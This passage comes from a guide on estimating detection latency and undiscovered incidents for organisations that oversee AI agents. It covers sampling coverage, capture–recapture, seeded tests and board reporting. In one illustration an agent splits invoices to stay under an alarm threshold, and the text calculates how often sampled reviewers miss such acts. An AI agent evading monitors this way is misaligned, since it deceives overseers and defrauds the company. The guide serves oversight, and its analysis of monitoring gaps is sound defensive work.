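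None of these methods can detect delays longer than the period the data cover. If another ten of January's incidents took a year to discover, the table above would look the same. This is a realistic worry, because Sangari and Dallal found two peaks in the delays for cyber incidents. Companies seemed to discover 8–18% of incidents almost at once and the rest much later.

A company can assume a shape for the whole latency distribution and extrapolate, but the answer depends heavily on that assumption. Seaman and colleagues examined 304 people who had died with COVID-19 by early April 2020. The average time from symptoms to death was 7.1 days in the raw data. After correction it was 19 or 36 days, depending on how they treated the growth of the epidemic, even though both estimates used the same type of curve. In the worked example, the 48 known incidents have an average latency of 23 days, but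 the true average could be anywhere from about one month to most of a year.

Recording when each incident began and when it was reported helps a great deal in estimating how many are still undiscovered. In *Predicting IBNYR Events and Delays*, Jewell simulated 100 insurance claims with reporting delays of about two years. After four years, 74 had been reported and 26 had not. Using the start and reporting dates of the 74 claims, his model predicted about 20 more. Using only the total, it predicted more than 3,000.

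### The floor that sampling sets

Reviewers who examine only some of an agent's actions will take time to catch it, however quickly they read. With coverage c and recall r, they miss any one wrongful action with probability 1 − cr. If an agent commits n similar acts, and the chance of catching each is independent of the others, the chance that they miss all of them is:

(1 − cr)^n

At 20% coverage and perfect recall, ten acts all escape notice about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). With the 65% recall that the lender's auditors measured, the figure is 25%.

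With coverage c and recall r, the first wrongful act that reviewers catch is, on average, number 1 ÷ cr. At 20% coverage and perfect recall, that is the fifth. If the furniture maker's agent splits an invoice every second day, the fifth split comes eight days after the first. Reviewers need 14 split invoices, which take 26 days, to have at least a 95% chance of catching one. They can shorten these delays only by increasing coverage or recall.

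Similar acts are often not detected independently. If the reviewers choose 20% of suppliers instead of 20% of payments, and all ten split invoices come from one supplier, they have an 80% chance of missing every one. Recall has the same problem, because an alarm set at $10,000 will miss all ten payments if each is $9,200.

### Estimating the unseen from two sources

Two ways of finding incidents can together suggest how many both have missed. Suppose that over a quarter an organisation's monitors find 40 incidents and its staff report 25, with 10 appearing on both lists. The monitors found 10 of the 25 that staff reported, or 40%. If they found the same share of all incidents, their 40 are 40% of the total, so the total is 100:

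40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100

The organisation knows of 55 different incidents, which leaves about 45 that nobody has found. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to count animals. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses Chapman's version, which reduces the error in small samples. For this organisation, Chapman's version gives a total of 41 × 26 ÷ 11 − 1, or about 96 incidents, with a 95% interval from 60 to 132.

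*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four conditions for the method. The population must be clearly defined, it must be possible to match cases reliably, the sources must be independent, and every case must be equally likely to appear in each source. Missed matches inflate the estimate. If the organisation missed that five staff reports described incidents the monitors had also found, the overlap would fall to five and the estimate would double to 200. The method works best for older quarters, since neither source has had much time to find recent incidents.

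Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If staff often report something because a monitor has just flagged it, the overlap is too large and the estimated total too low. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study, assumed that when the police and labour inspectors hear of a death at work, the doctor who writes the death certificate probably hears too, which would cause the same error. If staff instead stop reporting whatever they expect the monitors to catch, the overlap is too small and the estimated total too high.

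Some incidents may also be easier for everyone to notice. Suppose there are 90 conspicuous incidents and 200 hidden ones. Monitors find 36 of the conspicuous incidents and 4 of the hidden ones, while staff find 25 of the conspicuous incidents and none of the hidden ones. Both groups would be expected to find 10 of the same incidents (36 × 25 ÷ 90). The organisation would have the same figures as before and estimate a total of 100, when there are actually 290.

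*Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) says it is impossible to verify from two lists alone whether their sources are independent. It recommends dividing the cases into groups, so that the sources need to be independent only within each group. For example, an organisation could make separate estimates for payments, emails and software changes.

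It can also try different assumptions, as *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) does. The odds ratio in the table below is the odds that staff report an incident the monitors caught, divided by the odds that they report one the monitors missed. The monitors' list has 30 incidents that the staff's doesn't, the staff's has 15 that the monitors' doesn't, and 10 are on both, so the number unseen is the odds ratio × 30 × 15 ÷ 10.

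| Odds ratio | Incidents nobody found | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 78 |
| 1 (independent) | 45 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 145 |
| 4 | 180 | 235 |

Ratios above 1 are more likely in practice, because monitors and people both tend to catch the conspicuous incidents. The board should therefore treat 100 as closer to a minimum than a best guess.

An organisation can use a third source, such as customer complaints, to check the first two against each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources. Even three may be too few for precise figures. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low.

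### Seeded tests

A more direct approach is to plant harmless events and time the response. The auditor knows exactly when each event began and how many there are, so the estimate can include the ones that nobody finds.

At the furniture maker, an auditor could revive an unused supplier record, attach a bank account that the company controls, and enter two payments of $9,200 against an invoice for $18,400. The finance director and the external auditor know about the test, but the purchasing and accounts staff do not. The auditor records when someone first sees the payments, when the compliance officer recognises a problem, and when an overseer hears about it. After 30 days the auditor reverses the payments, whether or not anyone has noticed. Mandiant similarly advises companies to have specialists imitate attackers and to measure how long the security team takes to detect and respond.

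Suppose the auditor runs 11 tests over a year. Staff recognise eight of them, after 1, 2, 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and 26 days, and miss the other three. The median is 14 days, because the sixth-fastest of the 11 took that long. The average can't be calculated, because the three missed tests have no recognition time. Averaging only the other eight gives about 10 days, but that figure leaves out the failures.

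If staff catch all n tests, the organisation can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 3 ÷ n. This is the rule of three, which comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the miss rate p. Any higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no misses. After thirty tests with no misses, the true miss rate could therefore still be almost 10%.

Staff may learn to recognise planted events, so auditors should vary the dates, amounts and departments, and base new tests on incidents at other companies. They should also keep planted events out of the count of real incidents.

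### Better summaries than one average

One slow discovery can dominate an average. If nine incidents each take 2 days to recognise and the tenth takes 400, the average is about 42 days, which is far from every actual latency. The median of 2 days is typical of these incidents but does not reflect the 400-day one. A board needs the median together with an upper percentile, such as the 90th, which nine-tenths of the incidents fall below. With fewer than about ten incidents, it is better to list every latency.

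Neither figure helps if the mix of incidents changes. Suppose that in spring the lender recognises 10 serious incidents after 40 days each and 10 minor ones after 4 days each, an average of 22 days. In summer, a new monitor detects 90 minor incidents after 4 days each, and the lender recognises 10 serious ones after 50 days each. The average falls to under 9 days and the median to 4, although the lender has become slower at recognising serious incidents. Separate figures for each severity level would show the slowdown.

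Truncation still affects medians and percentiles. In the worked example, the company has found fewer than half of the incidents by day 90. The median latency of those incidents is 19 days, compared with a true median of 42 days.

### Targets that reward not looking

A target for detection latency can discourage people from looking for old incidents. Suppose a manager has a target average of 30 days and ten incidents this quarter, each recognised after 10 days. A search of old logs then finds five more that began 200 days ago. The search raises the average from 10 days to 73, so the manager misses the target even though the company is better informed.

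Deleting logs also makes latency look shorter than it is. A company that keeps logs for 90 days will rarely record a latency above 90 days, because the earlier evidence has gone. Mandiant found that intrusions involving the BRICKSTORM malware lasted 393 days on average, and the company's figures would understate the length of intrusions like these.

Targets are safer when they are set for things that people can improve only by looking harder or responding faster, such as coverage, results on seeded tests and the time a severe alert waits before someone opens it. Incidents found by searching old logs should have their own line in the board's report and count in favour of whoever ordered the search. The board can also ask how many incidents the organisation noticed before an outsider did. Victims were the first to notice in 52% of the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025.

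### A page for the board

The page below shows what the directors of a fictional bank with several hundred AI agents might receive on 30 September. The first eight rows group incidents by the quarter in which they began, and the last three cover work done during each quarter. The expected shares assume an average delay of 60 days, as in the worked example.

| Measure | January–March | April–June | July–September |
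|---|---|---|---|
| Known incidents | 55 | 50 | 27 |
| Share we expect to have found by now | 97% | 88% | 48% |
| Likely number after slow discoveries | 56 | 57 | 56 |
| Total estimated from monitors and staff | 96 (60 to 132) | Too early | Too early |
| Serious incidents, detection latency | 6 incidents: median 61 days, longest 170 | 5 incidents: median 58 days, longest 131 | 2 incidents: 12 and 30 days |
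| Other incidents, median detection latency | 38 days | 33 days | 18 days (too early to judge) |
| Other incidents, 90th percentile | 118 days | 92 days | 50 days (too early to judge) |
| Reports that have not reached an overseer | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Coverage of agents' activity | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| Planted tests recognised within 24 hours | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Older incidents found by searching logs | 4 | 9 | No search |

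The third row does not show incidents halving since the spring, though a director who read only the first row would think they had. The fourth row is higher than the third because it includes an estimate of incidents that would never come to light on their own.

The rise in coverage is good news. The better test results may be too, but with only 20 tests, luck could explain part of the change. If detection really has become faster, the bank has already found more than 48% of the summer's incidents, and the estimate of 56 is too high. The directors will have a much better idea by the end of March. Meanwhile, they should ask why nobody searched the old logs this summer, even though the previous search found nine incidents.
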